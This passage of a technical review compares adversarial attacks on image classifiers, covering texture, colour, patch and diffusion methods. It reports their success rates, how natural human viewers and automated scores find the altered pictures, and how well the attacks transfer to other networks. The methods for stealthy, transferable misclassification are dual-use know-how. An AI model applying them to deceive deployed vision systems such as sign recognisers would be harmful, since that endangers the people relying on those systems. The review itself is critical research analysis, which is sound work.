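2. They computed Gram matrices at four layers of VGG-19 and joined them into one long list of numbers.
3. They grouped the lists for each class into 30 clusters and took the centre of each cluster.
4. For each centre, they generated a texture from random noise, as Gatys and colleagues had done.

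For "leopard", this gives 30 sheets of leopard-like pattern. A small network, which Yang and colleagues call the agent, then chooses where to put a square on the victim image, which of the target class's 30 textures to use, and which part of that texture to cut out. The agent learns from the attacked classifier's scores to make choices that raise the score of the target class. If one square isn't enough, a new agent adds another. In the main version, each square covers 4% of the image, and at most ten are used.

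On ResNet-50, with 1,000 photographs, Yang and colleagues compared these squares with plain rectangles whose colour, size and position the agent could choose:

| Patches | Targeted success | Area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coloured rectangles | 25.90% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Target-class textures | 99.70% | 9.97% | 8,643 |

The textures worked equally well on three other networks, none of them VGG-19. The agent's search does not explain the result either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the agent with random sampling but kept the textures, the attack succeeded 99.80% of the time and covered 10.89% of the image, though it needed more queries.

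Texture made far less difference in untargeted attacks. Plain coloured rectangles covering 5.41% of the picture reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, and textured squares covering 3.10% did about as well. A plain rectangle can cause a misclassification by hiding the part of a dog that identifies it as a dog, but it adds hardly any evidence for a specific wrong class such as "leopard".

Plain colour is a rather weak control, though, because it lacks all detail, not just the target class's pattern. A search over thousands of placements might find useful detail in almost any texture, so pieces cut from the textures of unrelated classes would be a better comparison.

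Yang and colleagues also tested patches optimised with VGG-19's gradients, one for each class. These produced the target class 98.20% of the time on VGG-19, but at most 1.7% of the time on the other four networks. This suggests that the Gram textures carry more general evidence than gradient-made patterns do. But the comparison favours the textured squares, because they were used with thousands of queries to each new network and the gradient-made patches with none.

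Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 defended with adversarial training and layers that remove noise from its features. Textured squares covering 13.40% of the picture still produced the target class for 94.60% of photographs. On an adversarially trained ResNet-152, tAdv images caused errors of any kind only 2–7% of the time. Training against small perturbations should do little to stop a network from responding to real evidence of another class, so tAdv's low rate also suggests that its faint texture is weak evidence by itself. Part of the gap must come from the set-up, because Yang and colleagues could query the defended network, while Bhattad and colleagues had computed their images on ResNet-50.

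PatchAttack also isn't designed to look natural. Its squares have hard edges and are plainly visible. When leopard fur covers a tenth of a picture, "leopard" is not an unreasonable label. The experiments show that enough texture from the target class can change a prediction, but they don't show that an unnoticeable amount can.

### Networks trained to use shape

If texture misleads a classifier, one that relies on shape should be harder to fool. To encourage reliance on shape, Geirhos and colleagues had already trained ResNet-50 on a modified version of ImageNet. They applied the style of a randomly chosen painting to every photograph, so that texture no longer indicated the class.

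Yang and colleagues attacked one of these networks and found no extra resistance. With the same limit of ten 4% squares per picture, the attack produced the target class for 100% of photographs and covered 10.31% of the picture on average, practically the same as on an ordinary ResNet-50. Their interpretation of this as a surprising failure of shape-based recognition depends on which network they used.

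Geirhos and colleagues trained three versions. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often two of them and an ordinary ResNet-50 follow shape in the pictures that mix two classes. The figure for the third version, trained only on stylised pictures, comes from Geirhos and colleagues.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Share of shape answers |
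|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.13% | 22.2% |
| Stylised pictures only | 60.18% | 81% |
| Both | 74.59% | 36.6% |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.72% | 22.9% |

Yang and colleagues say only that their network was trained on stylised pictures. They report its accuracy before the attack as 77.70% in the text and 73.70% in the table, both far too high for the version trained on stylised pictures alone.

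The remaining two versions are closer in accuracy. On Yang and colleagues' sample of 1,000 photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 72.80%, 3.3 points below its usual accuracy. If the other networks lost as much, the last version in the table would score about 73.4% and the one before it about 71.3%. The 73.70% therefore fits the last version better, which Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, and 77.70% is probably a misprint.

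Shape-ResNet classifies by shape barely more often than an ordinary ResNet-50. The final round of training on photographs seems to have undone nearly all of the shift toward shape, so PatchAttack's success against Shape-ResNet is very weak evidence about networks that do rely on shape.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the test behind those percentages. People could identify the texture's class in only 42% of its pictures, and a network's share of shape answers can rise simply because it gets worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues built separate sets of shape-only and texture-only pictures and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label, with a score of 1 if it always ranked that label first. Shape-ResNet scored 0.68 on shape and 0.54 on texture, while the ordinary network scored 0.56 and 0.57. By this measure, Shape-ResNet learned more about shape but still recognises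 textures nearly as well as the ordinary network, so there was no reason to expect it to resist them.

The same problem affects the test by Jiang and colleagues. They made tAdv images using a vision transformer and tested them on other networks. The images fooled Shape-ResNet 25.4% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 25.8% of the time. Without an attack, Shape-ResNet mislabelled 6.7% of the photographs and ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.0%, so tAdv added about 19 percentage points to each error rate.

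Jiang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 whose training was meant to balance shape and texture. It made errors on only 16.4% of the tAdv images. The network seems to be more robust in general, rather than just to texture, because it also did better against attacks that change colour. One of these caused errors 20.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% on the ordinary ResNet-50.

A network's preference for shape may not matter much when the attacker has its gradients. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), a vision transformer followed shape 45.4% of the time on the mixed pictures, about twice as often as ResNet-50. Yet when Jiang and colleagues computed tAdv directly on a similar transformer, the attack caused errors on 93.5% of images. This fits the disguise explanation, because an adversarial loss can exploit whatever features a network uses.

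The obvious network to test is the one trained only on stylised pictures, with its 81% share of shape answers. But *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing background texture raised shape scores across 86 networks, and that training on stylised pictures raised them by about as much. Such training may partly teach a network to ignore background texture rather than to recognise shapes better. If so, it should help more against tAdv, which changes the whole picture, than against textured squares pasted over the object.

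## How much naturalness does a stronger attack cost?

The adversarial loss causes most of the errors and the texture or style mostly hides the change, so an attacker has to decide how much weight to give each. A stronger attack is likely to look worse. *CNCA* (2024), which presents a method for generating camouflage that hides cars from vehicle detectors, calls this trade-off inevitable because requiring a natural look leaves the optimiser fewer patterns to choose from. In its tests, loosening the limit on the adversarial part of the pattern made the attack stronger, but people ranked the patterns as less natural.

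This reasoning assumes that the optimiser finds the strongest attack at each level of naturalness. If it doesn't, changing the settings can make a picture both less natural and less effective, as sometimes happens with tAdv.

### What the weights do

At each step, the optimiser multiplies the gradient of each loss term by that term's weight, adds the results and adjusts the pixels accordingly. If it runs for long enough, it settles where the weighted gradients cancel out.

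Consider a simplified version of AdvCam. Let x be the amount of change to the picture, and suppose that the style, content and smoothness losses together come to x². AdvCam's targeted adversarial loss is the gap between the raw scores of the correct label and the target class. Suppose that this gap starts at 10 and shrinks by 2 for every unit of change. The total is then

x² + λ · (10 − 2x)

which is smallest at x = λ. The target class overtakes the correct label only when x is greater than 5. With λ = 4, the optimiser stops too early and the attack fails. With λ = 6, the attack succeeds and x² is 36. With λ = 20, it also succeeds, but x² is 400, and all the attacker gets in return is a more confident error. This is why it makes sense to raise λ in steps and stop at the first value that works, as Duan and colleagues did in several experiments.

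tAdv has no content loss to hold the picture close to the original, so a higher α tends to make the change more visible.

AdvCam's λ lies between 1,000 and 10,000, while tAdv's β is usually 0.001. These weights don't show which attack pushes harder towards an error, because the losses have different scales. For example, if two researchers run the same style transfer, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from 0 to 255, the second researcher's feature activities are roughly 255 times as large. The Gram entries are then 255² times as large, and their squared differences are 255⁴, or about 4.2 billion, times as large. To get the same picture, the second researcher needs an adversarial weight about 4.2 billion times as large.

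Teams also normalise Gram matrices differently, and the two attacks use different adversarial losses, so values of α, β or λ can only be compared within the same experiment.

### tAdv's texture weight

Bhattad and colleagues ran tAdv on ResNet-50 with four texture weights and three adversarial weights above zero, always using the nearest target-class image as the texture source. The targeted success rates were:

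| | α = 250 | α = 500 | α = 750 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.0001 | 99.88% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |
| β = 0.001 | 97.99% | 99.27% | 99.66% | 99.50% |
| β = 0.01 | 96.26% | 95.42% | 96.32% | 96.59% |

They state that a higher texture weight improves the success rate but makes the change more noticeable. Success does rise in the middle row, from 97.99% to 99.50%, but it falls from 99.88% to 95.92% in the top row and barely changes in the bottom row. If there were about 1,800 attacks per setting, the fall in the top row means roughly 73 failures instead of two. However, the last three figures in that row may result from the copying error mentioned earlier.

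Raising the adversarial weight β didn't reliably increase attack success either. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered it at all four texture weights. Perhaps a large β makes the combined loss harder to reduce in only 14 steps, but the paper doesn't test this.

The best result in the grid comes from the lowest texture weight and the lowest adversarial weight, so adding more texture does not help an attacker on the attacked network itself.

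More texture might still help an attack work after the picture has been processed. Bhattad and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression and with *feature squeezing*, a family of defences that simplify a picture before the classifier receives it, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing small blocks of pixels. The table shows how often the classifier still made an error and what share of viewers chose the altered picture as the realistic one.

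| tAdv setting | Chosen as realistic | After JPEG | After colour reduction (4 bits) | After 2-by-2 smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 250, one round | 0.433 | 32.89% | 62.79% | 54.94% |
| α = 250, three rounds | 0.425 | 36.33% | 67.68% | 58.92% |
| α = 1,000, one round | 0.412 | 31.49% | 52.69% | 51.24% |
| α = 1,000, three rounds | 0.406 | 35.23% | 61.40% | 56.31% |

Raising the texture weight α to 1,000 made the pictures less natural and also less effective after all three kinds of processing. Results for three other squeezing settings were mixed, but most also showed the pictures becoming less effective. Running more rounds gave a better trade-off. At α = 250, it raised the error rates by three to five percentage points and lowered the realism score by only 0.008. The higher texture weight did consistently make the pictures more effective against a different network, ResNet-152.

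### What viewers made of tAdv's pictures

The realism scores come from the three-second comparisons described earlier, which Bhattad and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used 200 altered pictures and their originals for each attack. At least ten workers judged each pair, and 598 workers completed at least one round. The researchers limited each person to five rounds and excluded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds.

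tAdv's scores of 0.433 at its mildest setting and 0.406 at its strongest mean that workers picked the unaltered picture 57% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did notice something, but not reliably.

Bhattad and colleagues call the drop from 0.433 to 0.406 not significant, but they don't report a statistical test. They mention both 200 pictures and 600 pairs per attack, which gives at least 2,000 or 6,000 judgments, depending on which figure applies. By a rough calculation, the drop is about 1.7 times its standard error with 2,000 judgments, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 6,000, it is about three times its standard error, well past the threshold. This treats all judgments as independent, which they weren't, so the true uncertainty is larger, though the small drop may well be real.

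BIM, a noise attack, scored only 0.332 to 0.355 when its largest pixel changes were about as big as tAdv's, but its changes were larger in L2 norm (about 0.12, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for tAdv).

One can estimate BIM's scores at tAdv's L2 sizes by drawing a straight line between BIM's two mildest settings (L2 of 0.030 with a score of 0.497, and L2 of 0.118 with a score of 0.355). The line gives about 0.48 at the L2 size of tAdv's mildest setting and 0.42 at that of its strongest. tAdv scored 0.433 and 0.406, slightly worse than these estimates for noise. The estimates are weak because they rest on only two points, and the real curve may bend. Still, the study provides no good evidence that people accept texture more readily than noise of the same L2 size.

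Results varied much more between classes than between settings. The table compares BIM's mildest setting with tAdv at α = 250 and three rounds.

| Class | BIM | tAdv | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merganser (a duck) | 0.75 | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| Hyena | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Golf cart | 0.48 | 0.35 | −0.13 |
| Beacon | 0.48 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Photocopier | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Umbrella | 0.39 | 0.40 | +0.01 |

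The noise in the BIM column is nearly invisible at this setting, so every class should score about 0.5 if workers had always compared a picture with its own original. But workers chose the altered merganser three times out of four and the altered photocopier about one time in four. Bhattad and colleagues comment that users liked some classes better than others. That makes sense only if workers often compared pictures of different things, such as an altered merganser and an unaltered photocopier. Such comparisons would also explain how 200 pictures could produce 600 pairs.

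If so, the scores partly measure which subjects look good in photographs. The differences between the two attacks' scores are more informative than the scores alone, because the same preferences affect both. By that measure, tAdv's texture made images of ducks, hyenas and golf carts much less realistic, but had almost no effect on the realism of beacons, photocopiers and umbrellas. An attacker can't use a single average to predict how much realism a particular photograph will lose.

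### AdvCam's push and region size

Duan and colleagues measured how AdvCam's success rate depends on λ and on the size of the altered region. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes, using regions from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels and λ from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising λ at a fixed region size improved the success rate by up to 20%, while enlarging the region at a fixed λ improved it by up to 40% (presumably percentage points in both cases). The region's area increased ninefold and λ tenfold, so enlarging the region improved the success rate about twice as much for a similar proportional increase.

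A larger region gives the optimiser more pixels to change, so no single spot has to look very odd. But a 120-by-120 square would cover more than a quarter of a standard 224-by-224 picture, which would be hard to pass off as a stain. Duan and colleagues didn't collect naturalness ratings in this experiment, so it shows how much each choice strengthens the attack but not how much naturalness is lost. An attacker who picked styles and positions carefully, rather than at random, might also not need to take either choice as far.

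Their human study used a different set of pictures. They took 150 photographs from five classes and gave each class a fixed target, for example "backpack" to "water jug" and "mailbox" to "entertainment center". They then attacked every photograph in three ways:

- PGD, with each pixel value changing by at most 16 steps on the 0–255 scale;
- the adversarial patch (AdvPatch), a circle placed on the object;
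- AdvCam, with another image of the same class as the texture source and λ raised until the attack worked.

Removing the failures left 132 pictures from PGD, 101 from AdvPatch and 122 from AdvCam. Then 130 people looked at these pictures one at a time and made 1,953 choices between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

| Attack | Rated natural |
|---|---|
| AdvCam | 80.7% |
| PGD | 77.3% |
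| AdvPatch | 19.0% |

People clearly found AdvCam's pictures far more natural than pictures with a garish patch. The difference between AdvCam and PGD is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Duan and colleagues conclude that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD. That fairly describes the result, but it doesn't show that either attack is hard to notice.

The study included no unaltered photographs, so AdvCam's 80.7% has no baseline. If people call 82% of ordinary ImageNet photographs natural, AdvCam's images look almost as natural as real ones, but if the figure is 95%, many of them look noticeably altered. The obvious patches may also have raised the ratings of the other two attacks, because a slightly odd mailbox looks more natural after one with a bright psychedelic disc on it.

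The 80.7% also excludes failed attacks. AdvCam failed on 28 of the 150 photographs, even with λ as high as 10,000, so the figure covers only the photographs on which the attack was easier. Fooling the classifier on those 28 would require a still stronger attack or a larger region, and the pictures would probably look worse.

The eight-person test by Shaar and colleagues, which did include untouched pictures, suggests that the set-up can strongly affect the results. Viewers took only 19.2% of the pictures from GI-FGSM, a noise attack, for originals, whereas viewers in the AdvCam study judged 77.3% of PGD's pictures natural. The noise may have been more visible in the later test, but viewers may also apply a stricter standard when they know that only some of the pictures are genuine.

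### Handling the two goals in turn

Both founding methods keep their weights fixed during a run. Ji and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. If the texture term is strong from the start, the optimiser has trouble finding any attack, and if it is weak, the finished pattern stands out. Their method, TSEP-Attack, trains a network to generate adversarial patterns for the rims of traffic signs and phases in the texture loss during training:

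L = L_adv + L_colour + g · w · L_texture

Here *w* rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first 600 training steps. The other factor, *g*, depends on how well the pattern's colour matches its surroundings:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−4 · (12 − ΔE)))

ΔE is the distance between the average colours of the pattern and the surrounding area, in a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people. At ΔE = 14, g is about 0.0003, so the texture loss has almost no effect. g rises to 0.02 at 13, 0.5 at 12 and 0.98 at 11. The reasoning is that nobody notices the fine texture of a bright red patch on a blue sign, so the generator should correct the colour first.

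The gate may also let the generator avoid the texture loss by keeping the colours slightly too different. At ΔE = 14, the colour-distance penalty adds only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the total loss, and the texture loss adds almost nothing however bad the texture is. Treating g as a constant when computing gradients would remove this incentive, but the paper doesn't say whether Ji and colleagues did so.

They also don't compare the schedule with fixed weights. Their ablation study varies only the width of the pattern. Wider rims made the attack stronger but hid more of the sign. They leave a study with human viewers to future work. Phasing in the texture loss could plausibly give a better balance, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

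Jiang and colleagues separate the two goals completely. In a single objective, they argue, the easiest way to increase attack success is often to let the picture drift away from the original. Their attack, APA, therefore has two stages:

1. Add a small set of trainable weights to the image generator Stable Diffusion and train them on the victim image, until the generator reproduces it fairly well even from a slightly disturbed starting code. This stage involves no attack.
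2. Keep those weights fixed and adjust the starting code so that the surrogate classifier mislabels the generated picture. The code has to stay within a set distance of the original one.

To test the value of this order, they built a one-stage version that left out the first stage and instead subtracted from the attack's score a penalty proportional to the distance between the altered picture's code and the original's. Increasing the penalty's weight made the pictures more similar to the originals but lowered the average success rate. The two-stage version achieved a better combination of similarity and success.

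This supports the two-stage design, but the one-stage version also lacked the extra trained weights. A version that kept those weights and used a single objective would show whether the improvement comes from the order of the stages or from the weights.

The comparison with ACA, an earlier one-stage attack, has a similar problem. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA's average success rate on other networks was 59.5%, and its similarity score (SSIM, where 1 means identical) was 0.61. The most comparable version of APA did better on both, with 75.3% and 0.67. But when Jiang and colleagues removed two additions that strengthen the second stage, APA's success rate fell to 48.3%, below ACA's, so most of the gain in strength evidently comes from those additions.

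The trade-off also remains after the first stage, although a better method gives the attacker better options. APA can adjust the text prompt's numerical code instead of the picture's starting code. With gradients computed the same way, this raised the similarity score from 0.69 to 0.82 but lowered average attack success from 88.0% to 62.1%.

Neither attack copies the texture of a separate source image. The closest equivalent is the style-based variant of Diff-PGD described earlier, but its example pictures don't show how much this order helps a texture attack.

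### What a sound human test needs

*SCOOTER* addresses the weaknesses of studies like the two above. In its standard test, each participant sees 50 altered pictures and 50 real ones, one at a time and in random order. They rate each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), so mild suspicion counts differently from certainty.

Before the ratings, participants take a short test for colour blindness and must find the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. During the ratings, six extra items test their attention. Three are heavily distorted pictures that nobody should call real, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. In the first experiment, 38 of 128 recruits failed one of these checks, even though all of them had said they were not colour-blind and spoke fluent English. Without such checks, a study would include many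 careless answers, which narrow the gap between the scores for real and altered pictures and make the attack's pictures seem more natural than they are.

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference between the ratings of real and altered pictures. A study with five participants would rarely find a significant difference, however bad the altered pictures looked, so failing to find one doesn't show that the attack is invisible. *SCOOTER* instead recommends an *equivalence test*, which starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points. The data count as evidence that people can't tell the pictures apart only if they rule out such a difference in both directions.

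In the main experiments, 346 people rated pictures made by six attacks, and a later experiment added a seventh. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. Each photograph showed a single ImageNet object with no visible editing, and the classifier labelled it correctly with high confidence.

| Attack | Type | Success | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
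| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Transfer-based | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

No attack came close to passing. The smallest gap is about five times the permitted 0.2 points.

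A rating of an altered picture means little without ratings of real pictures by the same people, because even real pictures can get low ratings. The real photographs averaged at most about 1 out of 2. Their average fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 in the three experiments with the smallest gaps, probably because subtler alterations made people doubt all the pictures.

The paper's own figures suggest a negative correlation between an attack's success and its invisibility, although the paper concludes that there is none. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success and the size of the gap is about 0.8, so the stronger attacks were generally easier to spot. Seven attacks is a small sample, and they differ in much more than strength, but the pattern fits the expected trade-off better than tAdv's results do.

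None of the six main attacks copies a texture. The most closely related is cAdv, the colour attack that Bhattad and colleagues published alongside tAdv. The seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, might be a partial exception. "FSA" could stand for "feature-space attack", which shifts style statistics, but *SCOOTER* doesn't expand the abbreviation or describe how the attack changes an image. Even shifting style statistics would differ from copying the texture of a chosen source.

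tAdv might well do much worse under the conditions of the newer test, as cAdv did. In Bhattad and colleagues' study, workers chose cAdv's pictures as the realistic ones 43–48% of the time, depending on the setting, slightly more often than they chose tAdv's. In the newer test, cAdv's average rating was −1.67, close to "definitely modified". This is partly because the newer test used attacks on a more robust classifier, which probably required larger colour changes. The participants had also just practised spotting modified pictures, and they spent an average of about seven seconds on each image, compared with three seconds in the earlier study.

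However, these conditions are stricter than many real ones. Someone who scrolls past an advert or drives past a sign hasn't practised looking for alterations. A picture could fail this test and still go unnoticed in ordinary use, so the test is better for checking a claim that people can't see the change than for predicting whether they will notice it.

### What automatic scores miss

Human studies take time and money (about £215 per attack by *SCOOTER*'s method), so many researchers report computed scores instead. The two most common, *SSIM* and *LPIPS*, compare the altered picture with the original. *SSIM* compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1. *LPIPS* compares the features a neural network computes from the two pictures at each position, and identical pictures score 0.

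Both scores measure similarity to the original, not naturalness. A viewer normally sees only the altered picture. If an attack turned a plain wall into an equally believable brick wall, both scores would get worse, although nobody would suspect anything. This matters especially for texture attacks, which are meant to make large changes that look ordinary.

Irshad and colleagues, whose attack imitates damage to traffic signs, report that stronger settings raised the success rate and lowered SSIM. More rust makes a sign less similar to a clean one even if the rust looks perfectly real, so the lower SSIM doesn't show that the signs looked less realistic. They also had 32 people rate real and attacked signs from 1 to 5, in random order and without being told the method. Signs altered by their attack scored close to the real ones.

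A high similarity score can be just as misleading. Jiang and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.98 for cAdv, the best of all the attacks in their comparison. But cAdv changes only a picture's colours, not its lightness, and researchers usually compute SSIM from brightness alone, so the change would hardly affect the score. LPIPS, which takes colour into account, was 0.15 for cAdv, also better than for most of the other attacks. Yet people in the newer human test found cAdv's pictures almost as easy to spot as those of any other attack, although that test used a more robust classifier, so the alterations were probably larger. Jiang and colleagues concede that such metrics can't fully measure visual consistency, and they add a comparison by eye. Their table of scores doesn't include tAdv.

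Averaging SSIM over the whole picture can also hide a conspicuous local change. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, the adversarial patch had an average SSIM of 0.959, while PGD noise had only 0.783. The patch covered 24 by 24 pixels of a 128-by-128 picture, about 3.5% of the area, and left the rest unchanged, so most of the windows that SSIM compares matched perfectly. People ranked the same two kinds of attack in the opposite order in the AdvCam study, where 19.0% called the patches natural and 77.3% called the noise natural. The noise in Ji and colleagues' test was probably stronger than in the AdvCam study, but viewers also don't average a bright patch with the untouched area around it.

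*SCOOTER* compared 15 such scores, including SSIM and LPIPS, with people's average ratings of individual pictures. No score worked well for all six attacks, but TOPIQ was the most consistent. This newer measure gives more weight to the parts of a picture that matter for its meaning. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and close to zero for cAdv. SSIM had the lowest correlation for SemanticAdv, at 0.07.

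Scores that compare whole collections of pictures did worse. A combined ranking based on eight measures put NCF first, although people found its pictures the easiest to spot. The researchers also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can process images, rate the pictures on the same scale as the participants. It recognised 96% of the real photographs and 95% of NCF's alterations, but only 29% of AdvPP's. So it could rule out a crude attack for about $5 for the full set of pictures, but it missed most of the subtler alterations that people still tended to notice. Newer models may do better. None of these comparisons included pictures from tAdv or AdvCam, so it isn't known which score, if any, would track how natural a copied texture looks.

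## How well do the attacks transfer to other models?

When tAdv has access to a classifier's gradients, it can make the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to nearly every image. An attacker without those gradients can compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. tAdv transfers rather poorly, and the AdvCam paper reports hardly any transfer tests. Some other style-shifting attacks transfer much better, so tAdv's poor transfer may be due to how it computes its changes rather than to changing texture as such.

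### The 2020 results

Bhattad and colleagues computed several attacks on ResNet-50 and tried the same pictures on two other convolutional networks:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (noise) | 17.33% | 12.95% |
| Carlini and Wagner (noise) | 16.50% | 11.00% |
| Spatial attack (moves pixels slightly) | 5.23% | 8.90% |
| cAdv (colour) | 28.56% | 31.00% |
| tAdv (texture) | 24.51% | 34.84% |

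They concluded that their two attacks transfer better than the older ones. tAdv got similar results, between 20% and 33%, with the other two networks as surrogates.

These percentages probably count any wrong label as a success, although Bhattad and colleagues describe their attacks as "transferable for targeted attacks", which suggests that only the target class counted. The table gives tAdv's success on ResNet-50 itself as 99.00%, which matches the misclassification rate they report elsewhere, not the targeted rate of 97.99%. cAdv's figure also matches its misclassification rate.

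Some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes that the networks would have made without an attack. Bhattad and colleagues don't report that rate, but under the spatial attack DenseNet-121 misclassified only 5% of pictures and VGG-19 only 9%, so the ordinary error rates are unlikely to be much higher. If they are no higher, tAdv added at least 19 percentage points on DenseNet-121 and 26 on VGG-19.

Their results on ResNet-152 are harder to interpret. BIM scored 1.08% on the ordinary version, far below its 17.33% on DenseNet-121, although ResNet-152 is much closer in design to the surrogate. BIM scored 1.38% on the adversarially trained version, but adversarially trained networks usually mislabel far more pictures than that without any attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 in a later test, described below, mislabeled 32% of unaltered photographs.

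Either Bhattad and colleagues kept only pictures that these networks labelled correctly, or the ResNet-152 figures count only pictures given the attacker's target label, even though the table's heading is "misclassification rate". In the second case, tAdv's 2–7% on the adversarially trained network is weak evidence of how often it causes errors of any kind. Its 11–22% on the ordinary ResNet-152 would also be rather impressive, because making an unseen network give a chosen label is much harder than making it give any wrong label.

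AdvCam has no comparable results. Duan and colleagues computed the attack on one VGG-19 network and tested it on another, which they call a "gray-box" setting. The networks were trained separately, so the test shows that the attack can survive a change of weights, but both have the same layers and were trained on ImageNet. The paper has no test on a ResNet, a DenseNet or a transformer, so its results don't show whether AdvCam transfers across architectures.

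### A broader comparison in 2025

Jiang and colleagues ran tAdv against newer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used ten models, six of them convolutional networks and four transformers, with four of the ten serving as surrogates in turn. Any wrong label counted as a success. The table shows the average success rate on the nine models other than the surrogate:

| Attack | MobileViT as surrogate | MobileNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
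|---|---|---|---|---|
| tAdv (texture) | 18.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| ColorFool (colour) | 24.6% | 13.5% | 17.2% | 23.7% |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.2% | 30.9% | 32.0% | 24.6% |
| NCF (colour) | 40.9% | 40.3% | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| DiffPGD-MI (diffusion) | 40.9% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 44.1% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 56.9% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 58.7% |
| APA-GC (diffusion) | 77.5% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 74.8% |

tAdv succeeded 93.5% to 99.9% of the time on the surrogates, but averaged only 19% to 26% on the other models. The ten models already mislabel 6.8% of the unaltered pictures on average, so tAdv caused extra errors on only about 12 to 19 pictures in every 100.

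The averages hide large differences between targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, tAdv caused errors on 43.4% of pictures for MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network that misclassifies 12.1% without any attack, but only 15% to 17% for three transformers (ViT-B, Swin-B and PVT-v2). NCF's rate also fell, from 71.2% on MobileNet-v2 to 19.8% on Swin-B, where it was less than five points above tAdv's. ACA stayed above 50% on all three transformers. Colour attacks therefore outperform texture attacks mostly on convolutional networks, while the best diffusion attacks do better on both kinds of network.

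Jiang and colleagues developed APA-GC, and several of them had also worked on ACA, so they may have tuned these two attacks more carefully than the others. This matters less for the comparison between tAdv and NCF, because other teams developed both.

Absolute transfer rates depend heavily on the test, so a single rate is hard to interpret without a list of the target models. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced NCF and reported an average transfer rate of 54.5%, well above the 35–42% in the later table. Its nine models made more mistakes even before the attack, about 12% on average, and included several small or old networks.

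The newest comparison, by Pan and colleagues in 2026, includes no texture attack, but diffusion attacks still transfer better than colour attacks in it. With ResNet-50, Swin-B and Mixer-B as surrogates, the colour attack cAdv averaged 27–46% on other models, the diffusion attack ACA 55–64%, and Pan and colleagues' own IDATA 57–65%. Their published averages for a fourth surrogate, Inception-v3, seem to include the surrogate itself by mistake. Without it, the three averages drop to about 21%, 37% and 38%. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the texture attack tAdv was 0 to 12 points behind cAdv, so there is no reason to expect it to do well in the newer comparison.

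### Why the two verdicts differ

tAdv didn't get worse between 2020 and 2025. It scored 24.5% on DenseNet-121 in the first test and 28.8% on DenseNet-161, a larger relative, in the second. What changed was the competition. None of the three older attacks in the 2020 comparison was designed for transfer, whereas NCF, ACA and APA all were.

The noise attacks in 2020 were also unusually weak. Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, ran BIM, which later papers call I-FGSM, on ResNet-50. The resulting images caused errors 83.0% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 72.8% on VGG-19, compared with 17% and 13% in the 2020 table. They allowed pixel changes of up to 16 levels on the 0–255 scale, used 50 iterations with a large step size, and accepted any wrong label. Bhattad and colleagues steered BIM towards a chosen label, and its largest pixel changes averaged about 13 levels. Pushing an image towards "nautilus"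 on one network may have little effect on another, even if pushing it away from "beacon" would have caused an error.

tAdv was also aiming for a chosen label in 2020, so the comparison was fair in that respect. It supports the claim that tAdv transfers better than a targeted noise attack that makes no effort to transfer. It doesn't support a general claim that texture transfers better than noise.

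Wang and colleagues tested noise attacks on the same standard set of 1,000 pictures that Jiang and colleagues used, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so a rough check is possible. MI-FGSM adds *momentum* to I-FGSM, so each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. OPS is the strongest attack in Wang and colleagues' comparison of methods that vary the surrogate's input.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
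|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 33.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 53.4% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| tAdv | 43.4% | 27.0% | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| OPS | 98.6% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

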